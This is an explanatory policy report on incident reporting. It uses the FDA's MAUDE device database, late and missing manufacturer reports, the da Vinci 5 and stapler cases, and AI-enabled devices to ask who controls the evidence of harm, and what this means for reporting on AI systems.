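# Designing AI incident reporting so that manufacturers do not control the evidence

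## Incident reports, evidence and who controls them

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of events in which a product harmed someone, or nearly did, so that regulators and manufacturers can find and correct the fault. US agencies run such systems for medical devices, vaccines, road vehicles, aircraft and computer security. The European Union (EU), California and New York now have laws that require incident reporting for artificial intelligence (AI). Definitions of an incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that broad definitions include near misses, while the EU's AI Act excludes them. In medicine, an incident is usually called an adverse event, meaning a death, injury or malfunction that a device or drug may have caused.

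Most of these systems rely on the product's maker, which is the manufacturer for a device or car and the provider for AI. The provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it to others, while the deployer is the organization that uses it, such as a hospital, bank or employer. The maker often decides whether an event needs to be reported, writes the official account, and holds the machine records that could confirm or contradict that account.

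### From an operating room to a public database

In a case reported in 2025, a surgeon was operating with a da Vinci 5, a robot whose arms hold the instruments while the surgeon controls them from a console. The system faulted and shut down. The surgeon had been sending electrical energy through an instrument inside the patient and lifted a foot from the pedal when the system lost power, but the energy kept flowing. Hospital staff contacted a technical support engineer at Intuitive Surgical, the manufacturer. After a couple of attempts, they restarted the robot and finished the operation with it. They reported no injury.

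Intuitive did most of the follow-up itself. Its staff went back to the person who had first contacted the company and learned that the energy had flowed for two or three seconds. A field engineer visited the hospital, reproduced the fault and replaced a video interface panel. The company's failure analysis team confirmed two error codes, but could not reproduce the fault after installing the panel in a test system and found no root cause. Meanwhile, someone had filed a separate account through MedWatch, a reporting programme of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It added that the surgeon had been unable to control the robot, that the robot needed two restarts, and that the sound of cautery stopped at the first. Intuitive confirmed with the hospital that both accounts described the same event and added the new details to its own.

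The outcome is report 2955842-2025-36597 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. It is one of 15 examples in a *Citizen Petition* (2026) that urges the FDA to seek a recall of the da Vinci 5 over power failures. The petitioners are advocates who chose their examples to make a case, but the narrative they quote here is the manufacturer's own. The database is moving to a new system. In March 2026 the FDA launched a combined Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it planned to extend to medical devices that May, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The launch did not change companies' filing duties, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

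### An account of the event and the evidence for it

A report is somebody's account, and evidence is the material other people can use to check it: the panel, the error codes, the machine's logs and any video of the operation. The da Vinci case shows why the difference matters even when nobody is hiding anything. In one account, the energy flowed for two or three seconds, and in the other, the sound of cautery stopped at the first restart. These may or may not be the same period. A time-stamped log of the instrument's output would settle the question, if the robot kept one, but a reader of MAUDE cannot see it. Nor can a reader find out why a hospital engineer could reproduce a fault that the laboratory could not.

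The design of the database explains part of this. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields of an entry, which record whether the device was available for the manufacturer to evaluate, when it was returned, and whether the manufacturer evaluated it. There is also a free-text field for the manufacturer's narrative, from which the FDA removes trade secrets before publication, but no field for a log file. A manufacturer can therefore file on time, fill in every field truthfully, and still be the only party with the failed part, the logs and the test results.

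FDA staff can seek information beyond what is on the report form. According to a National Academies account of the agency's review process, they pick out some reports immediately, such as those involving explosions or the deaths of children, and get more information from the manufacturer or hospital as needed. This is a useful check on what manufacturers report, but staff have to know what to ask for. They can also pursue only some of the several hundred thousand device reports the agency receives each year, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

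Evidence can also be lost without anyone deciding to withhold it. In another case from the petition, a hospital lost power and its da Vinci restarted with an error. Staff could not access the system's logs, so they undocked the robot by hand and completed the operation laparoscopically, through small incisions and without the robot. In a third case, a field engineer fixed a fault by replacing a controller board, and Intuitive recorded that it never received the product for failure analysis. Custody matters in such cases. It means physical or technical control of a record, including the power to read, copy, alter or delete it. A preservation duty, which obliges whoever has custody to keep records unaltered, protects the evidence but does not by itself let anyone else see it.

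The cases that follow are judged by five questions:

1. Who notices the event?
2. Who decides that it is reportable?
3. Who writes the account?
4. Who can read the raw records?
5. Who sees the report?

The operating team noticed the da Vinci shutdown, but Intuitive made the main decision about reporting it. US hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA, and both deaths and serious injuries to the manufacturer. This event involved neither, so the hospital had no duty to report it. Intuitive also wrote the account of the event and examined the part and the error codes. The public can read that account with any trade secrets removed. Only the MedWatch filing gave an outsider's account, and it supplied the details about the loss of control and the second restart. A reform can change one part of this process without changing the others. A longer form, for instance, would give the public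 a fuller account but no better access to the logs.

### Waiting for reports, or looking for harm

MAUDE is a form of passive surveillance, in which the regulator waits for people and companies to send reports. Both the FDA and a National Academies chapter on devices used with children describe the agency's programme this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists low cost among the advantages of such a system for AI, because a company incurs costs only when something has gone wrong and the government does not need to monitor continuously.

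Incident reporting is prone to underreporting, meaning that fewer reports are filed than reportable events occur. A nurse may blame a failure on a bad socket, or a company may decide that a complaint does not meet the legal threshold. Making reports compulsory does not close this gap. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and add that reporters must be equipped to notice the event.

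In active surveillance, investigators search records kept for other reasons, such as patient files or insurance claims, for signs of harm. For example, a hospital group could read the notes from every robot-assisted operation that ended as open surgery, and would find events that nobody had thought to report. MAUDE already contains a little information of this kind. The FDA tags entries for which the manufacturer drew its information from registries, electronic health records or medical claims, but the manufacturer still submits those entries.

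A search of routine records has a second advantage, which is that it also counts the operations where nothing went wrong. That count is the denominator, the amount of use by which one divides the number of events to get a rate. Without it a pile of reports says very little about danger. Take an invented device whose reports rise tenfold:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 10 | 100 |
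| Operations | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 operations | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share of events that anyone reported | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Actual events | 100 | 5,000 |
| Actual events per 1,000 operations | 10 | 10 |

The device's risk never changed, but the first row alone makes it look ten times as dangerous. Taking the number of operations into account makes it look five times safer, because hospitals grew less inclined to report. In practice the fourth row is almost never known, which is why the FDA warns against using its device reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare products.

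Real cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in its roughly three years on the market before that, and has received at least 100 since, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The increase is large enough to need an explanation, but the investigation doesn't give the number of operations in either period, so readers can't tell from it whether surgery with TruDi became riskier. The present owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi "was in use in a surgery where an adverse event took place." That is a roughly accurate description of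 what such reports can prove, but Integra is also the party most likely to know how many operations there were. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and a court order kept Reuters from reviewing the surgeon's records in one case and supporting material in the other.

The da Vinci petition has the same problem. The petitioners found at least 17 and perhaps 35 reports from 2025 of the power problem in the da Vinci 5. They also cite Intuitive's figure of about 2,683,000 da Vinci operations in 2024. Dividing that figure by 35 gives roughly one event per 77,000 operations, but this rate is meaningless because the operations cover every da Vinci model, while the reports cover only the newest model and come from the following year. The petitioners add that some reports carry the wrong clearance number or none, so their search probably missed events too.

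### Where the records of an AI system are

A failed robot usually has a part to examine, but an AI system that gives dangerous advice or deletes the wrong files leaves little except deployment data: its inputs and outputs, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a payment system, the model version, the settings, and any flags that safety filters raised. Repeating the prompt later is a poor substitute for this data, because the provider may have updated the model and many systems answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

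When the system runs as an online service, most of this material collects on the provider's servers because the model runs there. Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on another company's model. When a customer types a question, the bank's software adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the provider, whose computers run the model and return an answer. The bank can log what it sent and what came back, and the customer may have a screenshot, but only the provider can know exactly which version ran, under what internal settings, and how its filters classified the exchange. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of filtering. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs search for failures that both missed.

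Providers already practise active surveillance of their own records, while a regulator that relies on their reports practises passive surveillance. But the providers' monitoring is far from complete. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers faults in running a service. When harm is spread thinly over many users, Sidhu and colleagues think the people affected may be the only ones able to detect it.

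No single party has a complete record. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) issues a refund through a bank's own software, the provider may have a record of the instruction while the bank has a record of the payment. Spreading copies of the logs also risks exposing what people typed, often in confidence. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can recover sensitive details even from pseudonymised data.

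If a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) can be downloaded, however, a hospital can run the model on its own machines, and the developer receives no prompts, answers or sign that anything went wrong. The hospital may then hold the only record, or there may be none if it never switched logging on. A reporting duty that falls on the developer alone would produce very little in such cases. Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers of open models may be poorly equipped to track the models' effects, and suggest looking to the companies that host them, which can count downloads or queries. Those counts could serve as denominators for incident rates, but they would not show what happened in a particular conversation.

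### The case for having makers report

Many reporting systems start with the maker for good reasons, the first being that it knows the product. In the da Vinci case, the hospital could restart the robot, but Intuitive's staff had to interpret the error codes, test the panel and replace it. A maker also hears from all its customers and can correct a fault for all of them at once. An AI provider is even better placed, because it can search many deployers' logs for the same failure and change the model centrally. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting by developers to reveal harms that regulators had not thought to list, and to prompt companies to fix problems before they become expensive. They would combine it with voluntary reports from users.

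They add that reporting works well when regulators and industry both want to reduce the risk. A maker that fears a recall or a lawsuit has less reason to be forthcoming. US device rules try to reduce this disincentive by stating that a report is not an admission that the product caused the harm.

Intuitive's handling of the power problem shows the strength and the limits of the argument. In December 2024 the company wrote to customers that power fluctuations could repeatedly interrupt the system and damage circuit boards so badly that the system would not start. A hospital that had lost power once could hardly have worked that out alone. The letter advised customers to unplug the equipment daily, reset circuit breakers or fit an external backup supply. The petitioners object that this leaves hospitals to compensate for a design weakness, and that no public evidence shows Intuitive correcting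 the design. An outsider judging between them would want to know how often the boards fail and in which hospitals, and Intuitive probably has the best records of that.

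## The US medical device database: missing and late reports

Intuitive's reports are a tiny part of the FDA's collection. The agency receives over two million device reports a year according to its *MDR Data Files*, although another of its web pages gives a figure of several hundred thousand. The public files hold about 864,000 device records for 2014 and almost 2.9 million for 2025. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports (Schneider, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, 2025), so anyone else using MAUDE depends mostly on what manufacturers find out and when they report it.

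### How a report reaches MAUDE

Suppose an infusion pump in a hospital gives a patient too much of a drug. A nurse notices, stops the pump and calls a doctor. Who has to report the event depends on how badly the overdose hurt the patient. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the duties:

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
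| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need urgent action to protect public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
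| Importer | Certain malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Patients and individual clinicians | Nothing, but they may use MedWatch | FDA | None |

As in the da Vinci case, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone if the nurse catches the overdose before it does serious harm, even if the same fault could kill the next patient.

Once the manufacturer hears of the event, it has to decide whether the event is reportable, and FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) describes how. A designated unit in the company has to evaluate each complaint, which may arrive as a phone call, a service engineer's note, a lawsuit or a journal article. The 30 days start when any employee has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The company must report a death or serious injury if the device may have contributed to it, and a user's mistake with the device counts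 as a contribution. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The FDA presumes that it will happen again, so a company cannot argue that the fault was a one-off.

The company can still decide not to report if it has information from which a qualified person, such as a physician, nurse or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device played no part in the harm, or that the malfunction would be unlikely to cause harm if it happened again. It must document the decision and keep the file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. FDA inspectors can read the file, but the decision does not appear in MAUDE, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company files few reports because its devices seldom fail or because it seldom considers failures reportable.

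If the company does report, it fills in an electronic form with everything it knows or could reasonably find out by contacting the hospital or testing the pump. Before publishing the report, the FDA removes trade secrets and anything that identifies the hospital or the person who reported the event. If the hospital, the manufacturer and the patient all report the same overdose, MAUDE will contain three records of it.

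The da Vinci case is typical on the five questions. A nurse or patient usually notices the event, but the manufacturer decides whether it is reportable, writes the account, and holds the test results and any logs it has retrieved.

The FDA's new Adverse Event Monitoring System leaves these duties unchanged. It replaces seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. The main change for device manufacturers is in coding. Morgan Lewis notes that the FDA is dropping some of the country and event codes that manufacturers use in electronic reports.

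### Reports that never arrive

Much of what people say about missing device reports goes back to *Medical Devices* (1987), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined how hospitals handled problems with ten kinds of medical device. Hospital staff reported only 51% of the problems to manufacturers, according to the study's summary. They made 83% of their reports orally, without formally documenting them. If the same share of reports to manufacturers was oral, only about 9 in every 100 problems reached a manufacturer in writing. Staff were also selective about reporting problems that involved an injured patient or worn-out equipment.

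The often-repeated claim that under 1% of device events reach the FDA comes from the same research. GAO's full report, published in December 1986, found that the agency learned of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals. The reporting system was very different then. Manufacturers had been required to report only since December 1984, and Congress did not require hospitals to report until the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, according to an FDA history of the rules.

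GAO also counted device problems in general, many of which would not be reportable even now. Hospital staff estimated a 37% chance that a problem would cause serious injury or death. The 1% figure therefore does not measure the share of serious injuries that reach MAUDE today, although people often quote it as if it did. It is good evidence that a regulator relying on hospitals to report voluntarily received very few reports.

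More recent surveys still find that many clinicians never report. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools studies of health professionals and estimates that about 45% had ever encountered an adverse event with a device and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely. They are also percentages of people, not events, so a surgeon who saw ten failures and reported one would count as someone who reports. The gap between 45% and 17% is therefore a poor measure of how many events went unreported.

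MAUDE contains only reported events, so its data cannot be used to work out how many go unreported. Knowing how often doctors use a device does not solve the problem. In 2021 the FDA was receiving 100 to 200 reports a year about bronchoscopes, the tubes doctors use to look into the lungs, against half a million US procedures, according to BioWorld's *Medical device reports*. That rate of one report for every 2,500 to 5,000 procedures could mean that bronchoscopes seldom cause trouble or that doctors seldom report it, and the FDA declined to infer how common the events were.

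Comparing MAUDE with an outside source can at least reveal that reports are missing. Implanted defibrillators sometimes shock a heart that does not need it. When researchers divided the MAUDE reports of such shocks by the number of devices distributed, they got 3.5% for models whose wire runs under the skin and 0.2% for models whose wire runs through a vein. But *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* points out that trials and large registries have found comparable rates for the two. If the true rates are equal, clinicians and manufacturers were about 17 times as likely to report a shock from the models with a wire under the skin. The commentary's explanation is that doctors are more likely to report a problem when they are unsure how to manage it.

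A single multiplier cannot correct for the reports missing from MAUDE, because the shortfall can differ greatly even between two versions of the same treatment. To estimate it for a particular device, investigators need a second source, such as a registry or a separate set of reports that they can match with MAUDE's. They also have to allow for reports that reached the FDA but never entered the public database, as happened under a summary reporting programme that ended in 2019.

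### Reports that arrive late

Lateness is easier to study than silence because a report should give the date on which the manufacturer learned of the event, and the FDA records when the report came in. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the two dates for initial reports that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. There were 4,432,548 of them, from 3,028 manufacturers. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

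| Time from the manufacturer's notification to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were definitely late by the manufacturers' own dates, or 16% of those with valid dates. These late reports covered 1,004 deaths, 198,051 injuries and 401,442 malfunctions. BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but this figure includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. The paper more cautiously describes the full 1.2 million as "not demonstrably" on time, in a passage that MacKenzie quotes in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025).

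Reports about high-risk devices were late more often than others. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for class III, the FDA's highest risk category, compared with 6.9% for class I, its lowest. According to Schneider, three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). A few products may therefore account for some of the difference between classes.

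Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all the late reports in the study. Its manufacturer had been filing other reports about the monitor on time throughout, but filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the product. Everhart, interviewed for AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events study says* (2025), said such batches suggest that manufacturers "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". The paper says some delays may be innocent, such as when a company needs time to verify an event, but notes that the rules don't permit late reports whatever the reason.

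BD told MedTech Dive that it found the events it reported by reviewing 2 million service records, some from 2018, after an inspection in March 2020. It said the reports did not come from delayed customer complaints, and that it had since improved its computer and quality systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, did not respond to questions about the study, according to HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*.

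BD's account may well be accurate, but it is a weak defence under the FDA's rules, which treat a company as aware of an event once any employee is, including a service engineer. It also doesn't explain the roughly 449,000 late reports from other manufacturers. It does show how reportable events can stay in a company's files for months or years until an inspection prompts someone to look. Everhart and colleagues had to measure lateness from the notification date that each manufacturer supplied, so a company would have appeared punctual if it gave the date its reviewers found an old service record instead of the date the engineer wrote it.

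The true figures could also be worse because MAUDE, as MedTech Dive notes, does not show which events fell under the five-day deadline. An urgent report that arrived after three weeks would therefore count as on time. The study could not include events that manufacturers never reported, or establish whether any particular delay harmed a patient.

Delay can matter a great deal, however, because doctors and patients can't act on a pattern that only the manufacturer can see. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because foam inside them was breaking down. An investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

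The FDA already has the legal power to enforce reporting. Failing to submit a required report is a prohibited act that can lead to product seizures, injunctions, fines and criminal prosecution. Everhart and colleagues argue that the agency should use these powers, starting with warning letters. They would also make the notification date compulsory on the electronic form and publish a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. The concentration of late reports makes enforcement more practical, since pressure on three companies could address more than half of them.

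But enforcement requires staff, and in February 2025 the US government laid off about 180 employees of the FDA's device centre, though it later reinstated some. Everhart told AHCJ that the cuts would probably most affect the monitoring of devices already in use, because manufacturers' fees pay for the staff who review new ones.

Some people doubt that the FDA needs more reports or would do much with them. FDA Law Blog's *What Happens to Medical Device Reports Once They Reach FDA?* (2011) describes a government inspector general's finding that the FDA had not used device reports to improve safety. Jeff Shapiro, a lawyer at the firm that runs the blog, proposed abolishing malfunction reports so that the agency could concentrate on deaths and serious injuries. His proposal has some merit, since malfunctions made up almost two thirds of the reports in the study by Everhart and colleagues. Yet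 a malfunction report can warn of a fault before it hurts anyone, and the FDA does now use the reports it receives. Everhart and colleagues write that MAUDE is the most common source of information behind the agency's safety communications about devices.

Even if manufacturers filed faster, they would still decide what is reportable and write the reports. Everhart and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is to make active surveillance easier by putting each device's unique identifier into insurance claims and electronic health records. That would give someone other than the manufacturer a way to notice harm.

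### AI-enabled devices in MAUDE

Few reports in MAUDE concern AI. The database received 5.1 million reports between 2015 and 2019, and 215 of them concerned products in the categories for standalone medical software, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports about 823 devices that use AI or machine learning and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of these: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues caution that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, so the high counts don't mean that their products are bad.

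A lack of reports doesn't prove that a device is safe either. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE for 903 AI-enabled devices by product and manufacturer name and found reports for 52. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903, and the paper's figures imply that 29 of the recalled devices had no matching report. Some reports may have named the device differently, and a company can find a fault in its own testing before anyone reports an event. Even so, someone watching only MAUDE would have had no warning for about two thirds of the recalled devices.

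The reports that do exist are often incomplete. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of reports about AI devices lacked the event date, compared with about 22% for devices in general, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with about 13%. Manufacturers are not always to blame for the gaps. DarioHealth recorded that one user refused to help it troubleshoot, and another report describes repeated attempts to reach a user who never replied.

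A report's category also doesn't establish what went wrong. Both deaths in the sample were of DarioHealth monitor users, and nothing in either narrative suggests that the device was involved. In another case, HeartFlow's analysis of a patient's heart scan came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow filed the event as an injury, then concluded that a human analyst had made the mistake and that the software had worked properly. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label, which seems too strict because the FDA's rules cover harm from human error in using a device as well as from malfunction. Their broader complaint that nobody independent investigates before the company files is more persuasive. Readers have to take HeartFlow's word for whether the analyst or the software failed.

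The form can record a single wrong answer from an AI system reasonably well. The problem codes include one group for software and another for faulty output, and the company can describe the rest in the narrative. But the public data files have no separate fields for the software version, the input the system received or the confidence it assigned to its answer. Many manufacturers can also combine certain malfunctions into summaries instead of reporting each one. This option is available for 552 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied.

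Gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to report. A hospital may begin to treat older patients than those in the software's training data, or a change in treatment may alter the link between a symptom and a disease. The software then makes more mistakes although nothing in it has broken. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. No single case can show that the device is wrong, because even if its predictions were accurate, about 20 of the patients would not have the disease. The error shows only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the eventual diagnoses.

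Babic and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to report such drift because it is not an adverse event, but the legal definition of a malfunction may cover some of it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on its label. If a company found that its software was less accurate than the label claimed, that would arguably be a malfunction, and the company would have to report it if the shortfall was likely to cause death or serious injury. The regulation also mentions trend analysis as a way a company may learn that it needs to act urgently.

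In practice, the reporting rules do not require anyone to keep measuring a device's accuracy, so a company may never learn that it has declined. The reporting form is also designed for a single event on a particular date, while a slow decline has no obvious date and may have no identifiable victim. The company could explain the decline in the report's narrative, but researchers would struggle to find such reports or compare them across products. Users may not report the problem either. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency doctors who ignore a triage tool because they find it unhelpful. These doctors have no reason to complain to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has nothing to report.

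Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every quarter on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. This would provide information even when nobody had been injured. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. Measuring accuracy also requires matching the software's predictions with what later happened to the patients, and the hospital usually has those records.

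## Alternative summary reporting: injuries kept out of the public database

Until 2019, a search of MAUDE could miss millions of events that manufacturers had properly reported. Under alternative summary reporting, the FDA let certain manufacturers submit serious injuries and malfunctions as rows in a spreadsheet, and it did not publish the spreadsheets. The arrangement was lawful and hid nothing from the FDA, but almost nobody else saw the reports, which changed the answer to the last of the five questions.

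### How an exemption worked

Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, described the programme's origins in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a March 2019 investigation by KFF Health News. After scandals over underreporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began to arrive each month. The FDA had about 15 people to review them. Many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing", Kessler said. He proposed that companies instead send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, so that reviewers could quickly look for new problems or spikes in old ones.

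The FDA granted the first exemptions in 1997, though Kessler dates the programme's launch to 2000. Thirty-eight manufacturers took part in 2000, according to FDA's *Annual Report 2000*. Officials expected malfunctions of ventilators and surgical staplers to become eligible in early 2001, according to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH To Start New Year By Expanding Alternative Summary Reporting*.

The legal basis was a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that lets a manufacturer ask for an exemption from the normal reporting rules or an alternative to them. Each request had to concern particular, well-known events with a particular device. If the FDA agreed, it sent an approval letter with conditions. Under FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval For Adverse Events* (1997), for example, a company that took remedial action over an exempted event still had to file at least one individual report about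 it. Deaths stayed in the public system, except for sudden deaths from cardiac arrest in patients who had had certain heart valves for at least five years. Jeff Shuren, then director of the FDA's device centre, put the total at 108 exemptions in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*.

Each row held far less information than an ordinary report. The files the FDA later released list the manufacturer, the model, the date the company learned of the event, the type of event and codes for what went wrong, but they contain no narrative. If a company filed an unfamiliar failure under a familiar code, a reviewer would have seen another case of the old problem.

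### What a surgeon could learn about staplers

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals it with staples. Douglas Kwazneski was helping a surgeon in Pittsburgh remove an appendix when the stapler locked up. Kwazneski later searched MAUDE for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

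MAUDE, the public database, gained only 18 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2011 and 84 in 2016. But in 2016 the FDA also received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions in summaries that were kept out of MAUDE. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for that year's stapler reports would have found fewer than 1 in 100 of those the FDA held, and could reasonably have concluded that staplers hardly ever fail. If one jammed, the surgeon might have blamed a rare defect or poor technique.

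Clinical studies gave a very different picture. In the 30 studies reviewed in FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019), staplers malfunctioned in a median of 1.8% of patients. About three quarters of the malfunctions had no major consequences, but others caused bleeding or forced the surgeon to switch to open surgery. A surgeon who expects a failure about once in 55 operations has good reason to plan how to control a bleeding vessel.

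The comparison between 84 and 10,000 slightly exaggerates the secrecy, however, because MAUDE has separate codes for staplers and for the staples they fire. Manufacturers filed most of their public reports under staples, even though the FDA believes that the stapler was mainly to blame for many of the problems. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* gives a figure for the unpublished reports on both products, and ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* gives the overall total of 109,997:

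| | Public reports | Unpublished reports | Share unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staplers, 2016 | 84 | Nearly 10,000 | Over 99% |
| Staplers and staples, 2011–2018 | About 54,000 | Over 56,000 | Just over half |

A surgeon who knew to search under both names would have found thousands of reports a year and still missed about half of them.

The exemption also distorted comparisons between brands. Medtronic, whose subsidiary Covidien makes staplers, used the exemption, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. MAUDE would therefore have held a fuller record for Ethicon than for Medtronic. Christine Posin, a consultant who once managed a device firm, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports when persuading a doctor to switch products.

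Medtronic's exemption for staples ended in mid-2017. Its public reports about staples rose from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*. Public reports about staplers remained low, at 79 in 2018. The rule change is a much more likely explanation for the jump than staples becoming 11 times as dangerous. This appears to be a case of stimulated reporting, in which lawsuits, publicity or rule changes produce more reports without a matching rise in harm. In a March 2019 news release, the FDA said it knew of "an increasing number" of reports about staplers and staples, but did not mention the end of Medtronic's exemption.

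### Breast implants and heart valves

The gap between what the FDA received and what it published was even larger for breast implants. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the FDA published about 200 complaints a year from 2008 to 2015. The Southeast Missourian's *Breast implants reveal problems in tracking safety* reports that in mid-2017 the agency told manufacturers to go back and file individual reports of patient injuries. More than 4,000 reports appeared in the second half of that year and another 8,000 in the first half of 2018.

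Before a public hearing in March 2019, the FDA disclosed that it had received more than 350,000 reports since 2009. That was over 20 times the number in its public database in late 2018, according to *FDA kept hundreds of thousands of breast implant incidents hidden from public*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). An FDA spokeswoman replied that the agency had been reviewing the reports all along.

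The total does not show how dangerous the implants were. More than 10 million women had received them over the previous decade, and the FDA had warned that as many as one in five would have them removed within ten years because of complications such as rupture. The agency also did not separate injuries from harmless malfunctions. But patients were asking about less familiar problems. Jamee Cook, an emergency paramedic, had quit her job because of exhaustion, migraines and an autoimmune disorder, and could not have learned from MAUDE how many other women had complained of the same problems. When the FDA released the old summaries in June 2019, it left out the codes for patients' symptoms and illnesses, and did not add them until February 2022.

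A separate "registry exemption" let manufacturers report deaths in bulk. A registry tracks patients who receive a certain kind of device, and a medical society usually runs it. Manufacturers could summarise what they learned from a registry in a single filing and send the details directly to the FDA. Edwards Lifesciences reported more than 1,800 deaths of patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve this way between 2016 and early 2019, with up to 297 in one filing. Abbott reported as many as 347 deaths in one filing for its MitraClip heart device.

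The devices did not necessarily cause those deaths, and the companies had sensible reasons for using summaries. Edwards said summaries prevented duplicate reports from several sources. Abbott said the registry removed patients' identities, which made it hard to know whether a report would duplicate another. A registry can also supply the denominator MAUDE lacks. But the public filings contained almost no detail about the deaths, and an FDA spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had created the exemption without public notice or regulation. The FDA also had an exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits.

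### The end of the programme and the release of its data

KFF Health News found that at least 1.1 million reports had gone into the unpublished repository since the start of 2016. The reports covered about 100 devices, according to the FDA, which declined to provide a full list. The list had been public when the programme launched, and Kessler said he did not know why that had changed. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, had never heard of the programme, and neither had any of the leading device experts at ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on device safety. When the journalists requested records under freedom of information law, the estimated wait for one set was 22 months.

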